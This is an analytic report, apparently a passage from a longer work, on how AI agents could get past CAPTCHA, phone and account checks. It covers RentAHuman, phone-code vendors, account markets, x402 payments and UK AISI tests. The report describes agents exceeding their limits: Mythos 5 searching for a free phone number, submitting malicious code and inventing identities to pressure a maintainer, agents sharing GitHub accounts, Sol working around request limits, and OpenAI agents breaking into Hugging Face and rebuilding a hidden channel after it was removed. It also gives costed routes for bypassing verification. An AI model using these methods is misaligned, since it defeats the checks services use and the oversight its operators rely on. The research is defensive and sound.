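Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on RentAHuman in the site's first weeks and "didn't make a single cent", according to the headline of his Ars Technica article, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him even when he asked for only $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. The delivery turned out to be a marketing stunt by a person promoting a start-up.

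Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises an investigation of the site by the German newspaper Die Zeit. In it, the researcher Christopher Helm found that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. Of about 500,000 worker profiles, more than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. Three people had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them, but they admitted that they had approached it themselves through direct messages on X. Artificial Studio uses the story to promote the AI tools it sells, so its account is not neutral. The booking figure may also cover only direct bookings, not workers who answered a job post, which would explain why Mehta and Deshkumar recorded some filled places.

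The source of the money is also uncertain. On its Y Combinator profile, the company reports $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of opening. Recurring revenue usually means subscriptions, and Helm found that workers were paying $10 a month for a "verification" advertised as a way to be shown to agents more often. Much of the income may therefore have come from people looking for work.

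By March, people had completed some jobs for AI agents. *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human...* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an agent named Lobsty Klawfman that offered $270 to anyone who would release a lobster into the sea. Its anonymous operators said that it had thought of the idea and picked a worker from about 70 candidates. A man in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, released the lobster and posted pictures. The agent could not see pictures or video, so the operators described them to it, and it then scolded the man for the missing footage. He complained that he had not been paid, but the operators said they had sent the money and blamed the site.

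### The site later in 2026

The best later evidence is *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), which collected every post that searches returned on 31 May. The searches returned 980 posts from RentAHuman, one from its competitor Human Pages, and none from another competitor, GoHireHumans. More than half of the posts, 531, had already been cancelled. YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other posts that offered no task, which left 779.

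Only 72 of these posts had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and they came from 20 display names. The labels depend on what users or the site enter, so they cannot prove that an agent acted alone. They were useless in February, when 300 of 303 posts were marked "human", including every post that came through MCP or the API. Three-quarters of the posts with an agent or bot label were for tasks in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled human.

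YeckehZaare focused on what workers have to reveal to prove that they did a job. Employers asked for evidence of the worker's identity in 31% of the 779 posts, and in 24% they asked the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. The study does not separate requests to pass someone else's check from ordinary requests for proof that the job was done, but employers on the site often want what a human-verification barrier requires.

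RentAHuman was still running in October, when iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) described it as a place where agents assign people mostly brief tasks. On its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, the company claims more than 787,000 profiles. It still advertises to agents, but the suggested uses now include putting a sign on a busy corner, comparing designs and collecting data, all of which a human customer might also order.

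### What limits an agent that wants to hire

Money is the first obstacle, and for an agent acting without permission it may be the largest. A program with no payment account cannot pay even fifteen dollars, a trivial sum for a company. Some agents have tried to earn money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes e-mails from agents run by a company called iLands. Each agent has a computing budget that shrinks with every action. One of them, "Yun", had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform and had received no orders in 26 days. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports roughly half a dozen such e-mails in two days. The agents' stories of hardship may be part of the company's marketing, but the lack of customers is believable.

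An agent with access to its user's card can use it to hire people, but the payments leave a record. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, written by an Iranian attorney who signed up as a worker, reports that RentAHuman settles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers. Cryptocurrency is harder to trace to a person, but only 13 of the 303 posts in February quoted a price in it.

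Delay matters less than it did in the GPT-4 test if the agent buys a finished account rather than the answer to a puzzle that is about to expire. An agent that will use an account for months can wait an hour or a day for it, but a ticket purchase would fail with that delay. Most RentAHuman posts were never filled, and it is unknown how long the others took.

Agents and the workers they hire have little reason to trust each other. GPT-4 gave a stranger the password to its new account, and a worker who registers an account with their own phone number may be able to take it back later. Escrow is meant to protect workers, but it doesn't help those who do the work before their application is accepted. One of the February study's researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application, so the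 researcher wasn't paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, since nearly all the posts marked complete had no worker on record, but some posters may have been closing advertisements they no longer needed. If workers learn that such jobs rarely pay, agents will find it harder to hire them.

Workers could also refuse. The TaskRabbit worker had doubts, but accepted the first explanation and carried on. On RentAHuman, the request for help with login codes drew 79 applications and a job that involved posing as someone else drew 72, compared with a median of 29 per post. Those figures may overstate people's willingness, because applying takes little effort and some applicants might have backed out on learning more. But an agent needs only one person to agree. Reporting a post to the site would hinder the agent more than refusing the job, since the site could close the account behind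 the post. Neither study measured how often workers reported anything.

Telling workers that their employer is an AI would probably change little on a site where people sign up to work for AI. Knowing what the job is for would protect them better, but the purpose is often hidden. The JURIST commentary gives the example of an agent trying to track someone's movements. It asks one worker to report when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to note which car is parked outside. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and its principal see the whole plan. A request to open an e-mail account with somebody else's password is easier to recognise as suspect, so the worker can less plausibly claim ignorance.

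Labour platforms already run checks, but mostly on workers. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes sites that verify workers' identities and locations, and a trade in verified accounts. RentAHuman told the Iranian attorney during registration that its jobs were not available in his country. Similar checks on employers would help more against agents. Mehta and Deshkumar propose limiting how fast one account can post, requiring a person to approve risky jobs, and showing workers whether a post came through the website, the API or MCP.

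Legal liability deters people who have something to lose. The Maryland court's broad reading of the ticket-sales law could cover a hired worker as well as the employer. Liability is less clear when the agent chose the job. An AI agent has no legal identity, so someone else must be the party to the contract, and the JURIST commentary lists the developer, the owner of the account and the platform as candidates. Criminal liability generally depends on what a person intended, knew or recklessly ignored. An abuser who tells an agent to collect 100 e-mail accounts clearly intends that result, but a user whose coding assistant hires someone without asking may not have intended to hire anyone.

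Mehta and Deshkumar suggest placing a control in the software that connects the agent to the marketplace. It would stop the agent from posting high-risk jobs until a human approved them. An abuser who runs their own software could remove the control, but an agent that had strayed from its instructions would still need approval for those jobs.

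## Phone verification and the market for ready-made accounts

Many services text a code to each new user and open the account only when the user enters it. This check can stop an AI agent that has little trouble with puzzles. Claude Mythos 5 took about 260 actions looking for a phone number it could use without paying. An agent with money could have rented a number long enough to receive one code, or bought an account that someone else had already verified.

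### Why services ask for a phone number

In *Dirty Jobs*, a 2011 study of abuse work on Freelancer.com, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues argued that basic accounts had become so cheap to create that services needed to ask for something scarce. Phone numbers are scarcer than puzzle solutions because a phone company has to issue them, usually for a fee. A thousand phone checks may require hundreds of numbers.

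A service can also limit how many accounts use the same phone number, for example by refusing a second one. Google limits how many accounts people can create with each number, but doesn't publish the limit. Because these limits are per number, someone with fifty SIM cards can still pose as fifty users.

### Renting a number for one code

Vendors sell phone verification codes much as CAPTCHA farms sell solved CAPTCHAs. A vendor keeps thousands of SIM cards in racks of equipment, called a SIM farm, or gets virtual numbers from internet-phone companies. The customer chooses a platform and a country, and the vendor passes on the code the platform sends. The code shows the platform that someone can read messages sent to that number, but not that this person is opening the account.

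A vendor can sell the same number many times. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the researcher Anton Dek explains that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost on services in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and then profit from the rest. If a $5 SIM card verified one account on each of 50 platforms (invented figures), it would add ten cents to the cost of each account. A limit of one account per number would not prevent this, because each platform counts only its own accounts.

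Public gateways let anyone receive text messages on a disposable phone number for free. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) monitored 29 of these gateways and collected more than 70 million messages to 17,141 numbers in a year. People also use the gateways to keep their own numbers private, so a service that blocks their numbers turns away some honest users.

### What a code costs

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) records the price of phone codes every day. Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published a year of results in *Science* in December 2025 as *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including social networks, dating apps, cryptocurrency exchanges and ride-hailing services.

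The researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and chose from the top ten. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a vendor had to make its prices and stock freely available, and its codes had to be of similar quality to those of other vendors. The index uses four vendors at a time and keeps others in reserve. A program collects the price and the number of codes on offer for each platform in each country, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock. These are advertised prices, and the stock figures also come from the vendors. The researchers suspected some vendors of reselling other vendors' numbers, so the index may count some stock twice.

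| Codes for | Average price, July 2024 to July 2025 | Multiple of a CAPTCHA at $0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 | 80 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 | 100 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | 260 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | 3,240 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | 4,930 |
| Shopify, all countries | $0.08 | 80 |
| X or Instagram, all countries | $0.10 | 100 |
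| Amazon, all countries | $0.12 | 120 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 | 890 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | 1,020 |

Ten thousand CAPTCHA solutions cost about $10, while ten thousand phone verification codes would cost $2,600 at the average US price and $49,300 at the average Japanese price. An abuser who makes $0.50 from each account would still profit with American numbers but not with Australian or Japanese ones. An agent that has money and needs only one account could afford a code from any of these countries.

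The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

The high price of phone numbers in one country protects a platform only if the platform takes a number's country into account. Roozenbeek points out that a fake Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. Buyers can therefore use the cheapest numbers the platform accepts from any country, so the high price of a Japanese number doesn't affect them.

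WhatsApp and Telegram differ from the other platforms because their accounts show a phone number, which reveals the account's country. The researchers examined prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They infer that influence operations were buying local accounts. The pattern fits, but the index does not identify buyers, and scammers or ordinary campaigners might also want local accounts before a vote. The increase was also small, about 15 cents at WhatsApp's global average price.

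When the researchers bought codes to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms can often tell that they belong to an internet-phone company, and many block them. A number on a physical SIM card is much harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's. Assuming both vendors charged $0.26 per attempt and kept the money when a code failed, each successful verification would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second.

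### What happened when platforms tightened their checks

Early phone checks clearly affected account prices. Motoyama and colleagues report that after Gmail introduced them, its accounts rose to ten times the price of other web-mail accounts on underground forums. The classified-advertising site Craigslist began requiring phone verification for some advertisements in March 2008. By the end of that year, buyers were offering $4 for a verified account. Offers later fell to about $2, with a spike above $5 in October 2009.

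In 2011, workers bid $3 to $6 for a phone-verified Craigslist account, while a phone-verified Gmail account sold for about 25 cents. Each service's rules about which phone numbers it accepts, and how often, probably explain part of the price gap.

The price can also fall if sellers find an easier source of numbers. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) tracked 14 merchants who sold phone-verified Google accounts for $85 to $500 per thousand. Prices fell by 30% to 40% across the market during the study, after sellers started using free internet-phone services. One service required little more than a CAPTCHA to get a number, so passing the phone check cost sellers scarcely more than solving the CAPTCHA it was supposed to reinforce.

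In January, Google blocked the numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited other known internet-phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the most heavily abused carrier had supplied the numbers for 12% of them, down from 80%. But some sellers were using internet-phone services that the researchers had never seen.

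Google could not block every carrier that abusers used without also shutting out many honest users. Only 41% of the accounts verified through the worst carrier belonged to honest users, but the figure was between 91% and 99% for the next seven. Blocking a carrier with 98% honest users would shut out 49 of them for every abuser.

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, used the Google prices to compare higher fees with tighter limits. Suppose a number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account also needs a CAPTCHA solution and an e-mail address costing c. Then g accounts cost

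K × ⌈g/m⌉ + g × c,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A single code for one account cost $0.14, a bulk SIM card cost up to $0.42 and could verify at least five accounts, and c was $0.0057. Sixty accounts with a separate code for each would cost

60 × ($0.14 + $0.0057) = $8.74,

but with five accounts on each SIM card they would cost only

12 × $0.42 + 60 × $0.0057 = $5.38.

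Raising the price of a code by one cent would cost an honest user one cent and this bulk buyer nothing, because the buyer uses SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number would return the bulk buyer's bill to $8.74 without making anyone's first account more expensive. But it would inconvenience families who share a phone and people with good reasons to keep several accounts, and the model leaves out that inconvenience. The model also uses prices that are more than a decade old and does not cover a vendor who reuses a number across platforms.

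### Accounts made in advance

Services usually check a phone number when someone opens an account. Unlike a CAPTCHA token, which expires within minutes, a verified account can remain usable for years by anyone who has the password, so someone who buys one may never have to pass the sign-up check.

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, studied this trade with Twitter's permission. Over ten months they bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, at a median price of four cents. When Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA at sign-up, the merchants failed 92% of the time, but they kept trying until they had enough accounts. Buyers never had to deal with those failures, and 70% of orders arrived within a day.

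The accounts had been in stock for a median of 31 days, and those from one merchant for a median of 323 days. Merchants advertised the accounts' age as an advantage. Services may close a new account on weak evidence, but they require stronger evidence to close an older one, to avoid shutting out real users. Twitter eventually detected only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed inactive.

Twitter did not require a phone number at the time. Many of the same merchants sold Facebook accounts for $0.10 without phone verification and $0.45 to $1.50 with it. Phone verification therefore raised the price, even though buyers did not have to complete it themselves.

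Twitter then closed about 95% of the accounts that the 27 merchants had registered, including unsold stock. The researchers immediately ordered more from ten merchants and received 14,067 accounts, of which Twitter had already suspended 90%. Two weeks later, only 54% of a new batch of 6,879 accounts had been suspended. The researchers saw no appreciable rise in prices. Signing up was as easy as before, so the merchants could restock. If a platform instead tightens its sign-up check without closing existing accounts, merchants can keep selling their old stock and may be able to charge more for it.

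Buyers can also commission new accounts from many different people. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who obtained 2,290 YouTube accounts from workers on an odd-jobs site for $251.90, or 11 cents each. The client paid only for accounts for which YouTube had not requested phone verification. Methods that look for many accounts created by one person would probably miss these, because real people had made them separately. An e-mail account on RentAHuman cost $12 to $15, more than a hundred times as much as each YouTube account.

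Accounts with an established audience are much more expensive. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found about 38,000 accounts listed at a total of more than $64 million, with median asking prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. An Instagram phone code costs about $0.10, so these buyers must be paying mainly for followers and history. Platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the accounts the researchers identified as fraudulent.

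An AI agent can skip registration by buying a ready-made account and logging in. The main risk is that the seller will keep using the account or resell it. In the Twitter study, Thomas and colleagues found that someone logged back into 10% of the accounts after the sale, and that merchants resold 6% to other customers. The researchers had deliberately left the passwords unchanged, so a buyer who changed them would probably have fewer of these problems.

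A service can make old accounts less useful by repeating the check. In the Google study, Thomas and colleagues found that abusers' phone numbers typically lasted less than an hour, compared with a month for honest users' numbers. A second code sent several weeks later would therefore often go to a number the account's buyer could not access. The repeated check would also lock out honest users who had changed their number, unless the service offered them another way to prove the account was theirs.

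### SIM registration and bans on SIM farms

Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers in ways that a single platform cannot. Russia banned registering accounts on other people's behalf in 2025, and by September vendors had suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers. According to the University of Cambridge, vendors operating from Russia continued to sell codes for other countries. The law therefore removed one source of cheap numbers, but buyers who don't need a Russian number can use one from another country.

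Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, prohibits possessing or supplying a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* explains the offences and the legitimate uses of devices that hold several SIM cards. The government had planned for the ban to start six months after the Act became law. On that schedule, it would have had only a few weeks to affect prices by early December. The index's average of $0.10 for UK numbers predates the Act, so it can serve as a baseline for judging the ban later. British police will have difficulty reaching farms abroad.

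Other countries require people to register each SIM card in their own name, but sellers can get round this. In August 2026, police in Ahmedabad, India, alleged that a sales agent for several phone companies had used customers' fingerprints to activate extra SIM cards without their knowledge. *Ahmedabad Cyber Police bust ‘Boss Scam’ ring, exposing 4,500 SIM cards* (Singh, 2026) reports that the agent sold about 21,000 verification codes over five years for around 100 rupees (roughly a dollar) each. Codes for WhatsApp cost around 250 rupees, more than twice the global average in the Cambridge index. Registration may have raised the price, though one seller's prices are weak evidence.

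Each SIM card was registered, but to a customer who knew nothing about it. Police still traced the cards to the agent and made two arrests, so the records were of some use after the fraud.

The trade continued elsewhere in India. In September, Mumbai police arrested three people who had allegedly supplied WhatsApp accounts to investment fraudsters abroad, and seized 669 SIM cards and 100 handsets, as Apraj (2026) reports in *Mumbai Cyber Crime*. Two months later, Maharashtra police seized 12,000 SIM cards from a network that used false identity details, according to Manasvi (2026) in *Maharashtra Police bust Dubai-linked cyber fraud network; seven arrested*.

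India has also ordered messaging services to adopt SIM binding, under which an account works only while the SIM card that registered it is in the phone. This would make ready-made accounts harder to sell, because the password would be useless without the card. A seller could still mail the card to the buyer, or keep it in a phone that the buyer controls remotely, but each account would need its own card.

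The Indian government has postponed the deadline for SIM binding from the end of February to the end of 2026, and service providers argue that no Indian law allows the rule. Commsrisk, a news site that covers telecoms fraud, links early work on SIM binding to a 30% fall in WhatsApp bans, but cautions that this reflects only partial compliance. The fall could mean either that there was less abuse or that WhatsApp caught less of it. WhatsApp banned 31 million accounts with Indian numbers in the first quarter of 2025, so the potential scale is large.

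SIM registration also burdens people who have nothing to do with fraud. Where every SIM card requires an identity document, people without accepted papers, such as some refugees, cannot get a number in their own name. To pass a phone check on any service, they have to borrow a number or buy a card that someone else registered. Whoever registered the card can take back the number, along with any account that uses it for login codes. A strict limit on accounts per number makes borrowing harder, because the lender may already have reached the limit. Neither the Cambridge index nor the Indian police cases show how many people this affects.

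## Agents that get access from other agents

An agent that fails a sign-up check could borrow or buy an account from an agent that passed. If agents did this routinely, a service would have to stop every agent at sign-up to keep any of them out.

### One entry for many agents

The argument has three steps:

1. A service applies its check once, when someone opens an account.
2. Whoever holds the account can share it or sell it.
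3. A population of agents therefore needs only one member, or one seller, that can get in.

Suppose each agent has a chance q of passing the check and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n agents passes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 2% (an assumed rate), there is an 87% chance that at least one of a hundred agents gets an account. The hundred agents can also split the cost of a $15 e-mail account from RentAHuman, which comes to 15 cents each.

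Copies of the same model tend to fail at the same point. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to register at the Python package index, it had no money for a phone number, and a hundred copies without money would have faced the same obstacle. Adding one member with a payment card may help a group more than adding fifty without one.

The group also gets only one account. That is enough to read restricted pages or publish code, but it doesn't help much with rigging a poll, because a hundred agents sharing one account have only one vote.

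### Shared accounts in a UK government test

Agents shared accounts in July 2026 during tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The institute gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

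AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. It had not told the agents what they could use the internet for, and some prompts wrongly ruled out the intended solution. It also had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
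|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One Mythos 5 agent left GitHub accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents found and reused the accounts. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, agents in separate runs controlled the same account and exchanged messages through it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its model GPT-5.6 Sol used GitHub access that another developer's agent had left in public.

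Even with that access, Sol had to register for itself at other services and go through their checks. Sol opened accounts with six providers and passed four CAPTCHAs, according to AISI's technical report, as cited in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a human maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

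The incident shows that agents will leave access for others and that others will use it, but it doesn't show an agent getting past a check that would otherwise have kept it out. Mythos 5 agents opened several GitHub accounts themselves, so some of the agents that used shared access could probably have opened their own. The agents were also all attempting the same kind of exercise and lost nothing by sharing.

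Observers disagree about how far the case applies to ordinary agents. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the test conditions (Willison, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that similar behaviour in models from several developers suggests a stubborn problem. AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had the correct instructions.

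An agent can also use access that nobody meant to share. In a separate incident, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*. Where the entry check is weak or absent, agents do not need to share access. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki that was open to community editing.

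### Bans, request limits and liability

The first step of the argument holds for most accounts but fails where a service repeats its check, for example by requiring a second phone code. Binding an account to one device would weaken the second step.

Sharing an account is risky because a ban triggered by one agent cuts off all of them. Suppose each agent's activity independently has a 1% chance of getting its account banned on any given day (an assumed rate). An agent with its own account then has a 99% chance of still having it the next day, while an account shared by a hundred agents has only a 37% chance of lasting that long.

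A ban helps only if it comes in time and the agents can't easily replace what they lost. In the UK case, AISI's own security monitoring flagged the activity three days after it began. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing access from the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach, which had spent weeks sharing login details and assignments through an internal company system. Scientific American reports that OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the login details and deleted the agents' message board, but the agents found another way to communicate and resumed working together. Similarly, the account merchants in the Twitter study restocked within weeks after Twitter closed nearly all their accounts.

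Request limits reduce the number of agents that one account can serve. If a service allows r requests an hour per account and each agent needs d, then N agents need

N × d / r

accounts, rounded up. With a limit of 1,000 requests an hour and agents that each need 200 (invented figures), an account serves five agents and a hundred agents need 20 accounts. The group must therefore get past the sign-up check 20 times. OpenAI reports that Sol tried to get around request limits and tried account recovery, which suggests that the borrowed access did not meet its needs.

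A limit on each user's activity has to be high enough for the heaviest honest users, so it does little to stop agents from sharing one user's access if each makes only a few requests. A limit of one post a day would restrict this sharing far more than a limit of a thousand page views an hour.

Liability may deter people who sell accounts, as the court case against the ticket brokers suggests. It is harder to apply when agents share access for free, because there is no sale to trace. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people create agents and give them tasks, so people have to take responsibility for what the agents do. AISI identified itself as the operator and contacted those affected, but an abuser running the same agents would have tried to stay hidden.

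These countermeasures weaken the conclusion without refuting it. Many agents can share one account if they use it lightly and the service is slow to notice, but a busy group needs a steady supply of accounts.

### How one agent pays another

The agents in the UK tests had similar tasks. An agent with no such common interest would probably want something in return for access, and software can now make small payments without a person approving each one. The most widely used system is x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. If one agent sells company data and another wants a page of it, the purchase works like this:

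1. The buyer requests the page.
2. The seller's server replies with a price and the web's long-dormant status code 402, "Payment Required".
3. The buyer signs an authorisation for that amount, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger, and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the page.

The blockchain network Stellar advertises this arrangement as requiring "No accounts, no subscriptions, no API keys". A buyer therefore has no sign-up check to pass and no reason to borrow someone else's account.

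Charging for access can also partly replace a CAPTCHA. If a site charged one cent a page (an assumed price), scraping a million pages would cost $10,000, ten times the cost of solving one CAPTCHA per page at $1 per thousand, and the money would go to the site instead of a solving service. But whoever runs a social network or a poll needs to know that its users are different people, and a payment does not show that.

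Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to show whether a user authorised an agent's purchase. It relies on cryptographically signed "mandates" (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). A merchant can check the mandate before accepting the order, but the mandate is separate from a signed identity for the agent itself. Google developed AP2 with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026 (OpenZeppelin, 2026).

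The two protocols can work together, with AP2 recording the user's permission and x402 moving the money. With x402 alone, the seller learns that the buyer can pay but not who is responsible for that buyer.

### What the payment records show

Most of the available figures concern x402, because its payments appear on public blockchains, but the figures differ enormously. The largest detailed study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers 280 days of payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, covered two more blockchains for the analysis company TRM Labs. Other counts come from Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) and Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

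| Source | Payments | Value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 |
| Hodge | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 |
| Visa | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | x402 since May 2025, value adjusted |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | Base, 21 facilitators |
| Bitquery | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | Five blockchains, August 2026 only |

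Bitquery's total is so high because it includes every payment that uses the same kind of signed authorisation, whether or not it went through a known x402 facilitator. One service for moving money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the value. Ling and colleagues found that counting every such payment on Base would have raised their total from $44.1 million to $772 million.

Even payments through known facilitators may not be real sales. A seller can inflate its figures by paying itself, since the facilitator covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They grouped wallets that were first funded by the same distinctive source or whose addresses shared a pattern unlikely to occur by chance.

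| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the payer's group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. The payments between wallets in one group are harder to judge because a company that manages wallets for many customers might produce the same pattern.

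Payments outside any identified group totaled $12.8 million, of which only $187,861 is known to have reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue. Ling and colleagues estimate that independent trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious.

An independent buyer may also be an ordinary script. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, leaving $25.6 million in payments. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months, appeared to come from AI agents. The stricter test required varied payments over several months, so it would miss an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price.

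The purchases are mostly small technical services. Blockport's *Payment rails expand as agents make modest purchases* cites web-scraping queries at about one cent each, rented browser sessions and image generation as examples. Few sellers earn much. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base received $2.50 in August, and that fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment the following month.

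Agents rarely seem to act as resellers. Ling and colleagues found clusters in which many wallets paid one central recipient and little money moved on to other sellers. If resale were common, money would pass through chains of wallets. The 40 largest recipients also had almost no payers in common. An ordinary billing system can produce the same pattern, so it does not prove that the payments were fake, but it gives little sign of agents trading widely with each other.

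### Simulated markets

Simulations show how agents might behave if such trade grew. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. Bansal and colleagues ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were invented restaurants and building contractors. The agents searched for sellers, exchanged messages, made offers and paid.

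Each customer's result was

value × fit − price,

where value was twice the average price of the requested items. Fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who wanted $20 worth of food at average prices would gain $22 from a correct order costing $18, but lose $18 on an incorrect one.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers when the system gave them the three best-matching businesses, but did less well when they had to search for themselves. More choice also reduced the gain. In the restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced it by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

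How quickly an offer arrived mattered more than how good it was. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later offers, though GPT-4.1 in the contractor market accepted the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third.

Some sellers added false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent money to the dishonest sellers.

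An agent buying a verified account would face similar problems, since it cannot easily tell before paying whether the account works or how many others have the password. A buyer that accepts the first offer and believes false credentials would often waste its money. The models tested were from 2025, and their market had no reviews, refunds or repeat dealings, so current agents in an established market might choose better.

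### No evidence of agents selling verified access

There is no public evidence that AI agents sell verified accounts or passed checks to other agents. The UK agents shared access for free, and the agents in Microsoft's simulation sold only meals and building work. None of the x402 studies identifies such a sale.

The payment records could easily miss a sale of accounts. A blockchain shows the amount and the two wallets but not what the buyer received, and a seller of accounts would have good reason to stay out of a public catalogue. In Ling and colleagues' data, most of the money that left the payer's group went to recipients the researchers could not name.

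An agent entering this trade would also compete with established account merchants and solving services run by humans. The social media accounts that researchers found on sale in 2024 had a higher combined asking price than the total of all the payments Hodge counted, though many may never have sold. An agent that resold these accounts would still depend on the people and phone numbers behind them. It could make the accounts easier for other agents to find and buy, but it would not add to the supply unless it could pass the checks itself.

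If such a market did develop on x402, investigators would have trouble identifying who was responsible. Hodge points out that no person approves each payment and that most agents' owners have not declared themselves in public registries. An AP2 mandate would link a purchase to the user who authorised it, so anyone trading in accounts has a reason to avoid AP2.

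## Personhood credentials and the one-per-person limit

To limit accounts per person instead of per phone number or payment card, a website needs a way to count people, ideally without identifying them. In August 2024, Adler and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford, MIT and other institutions, proposed one called a personhood credential. This digital credential shows that its holder is a person without showing which person.

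### Two requirements

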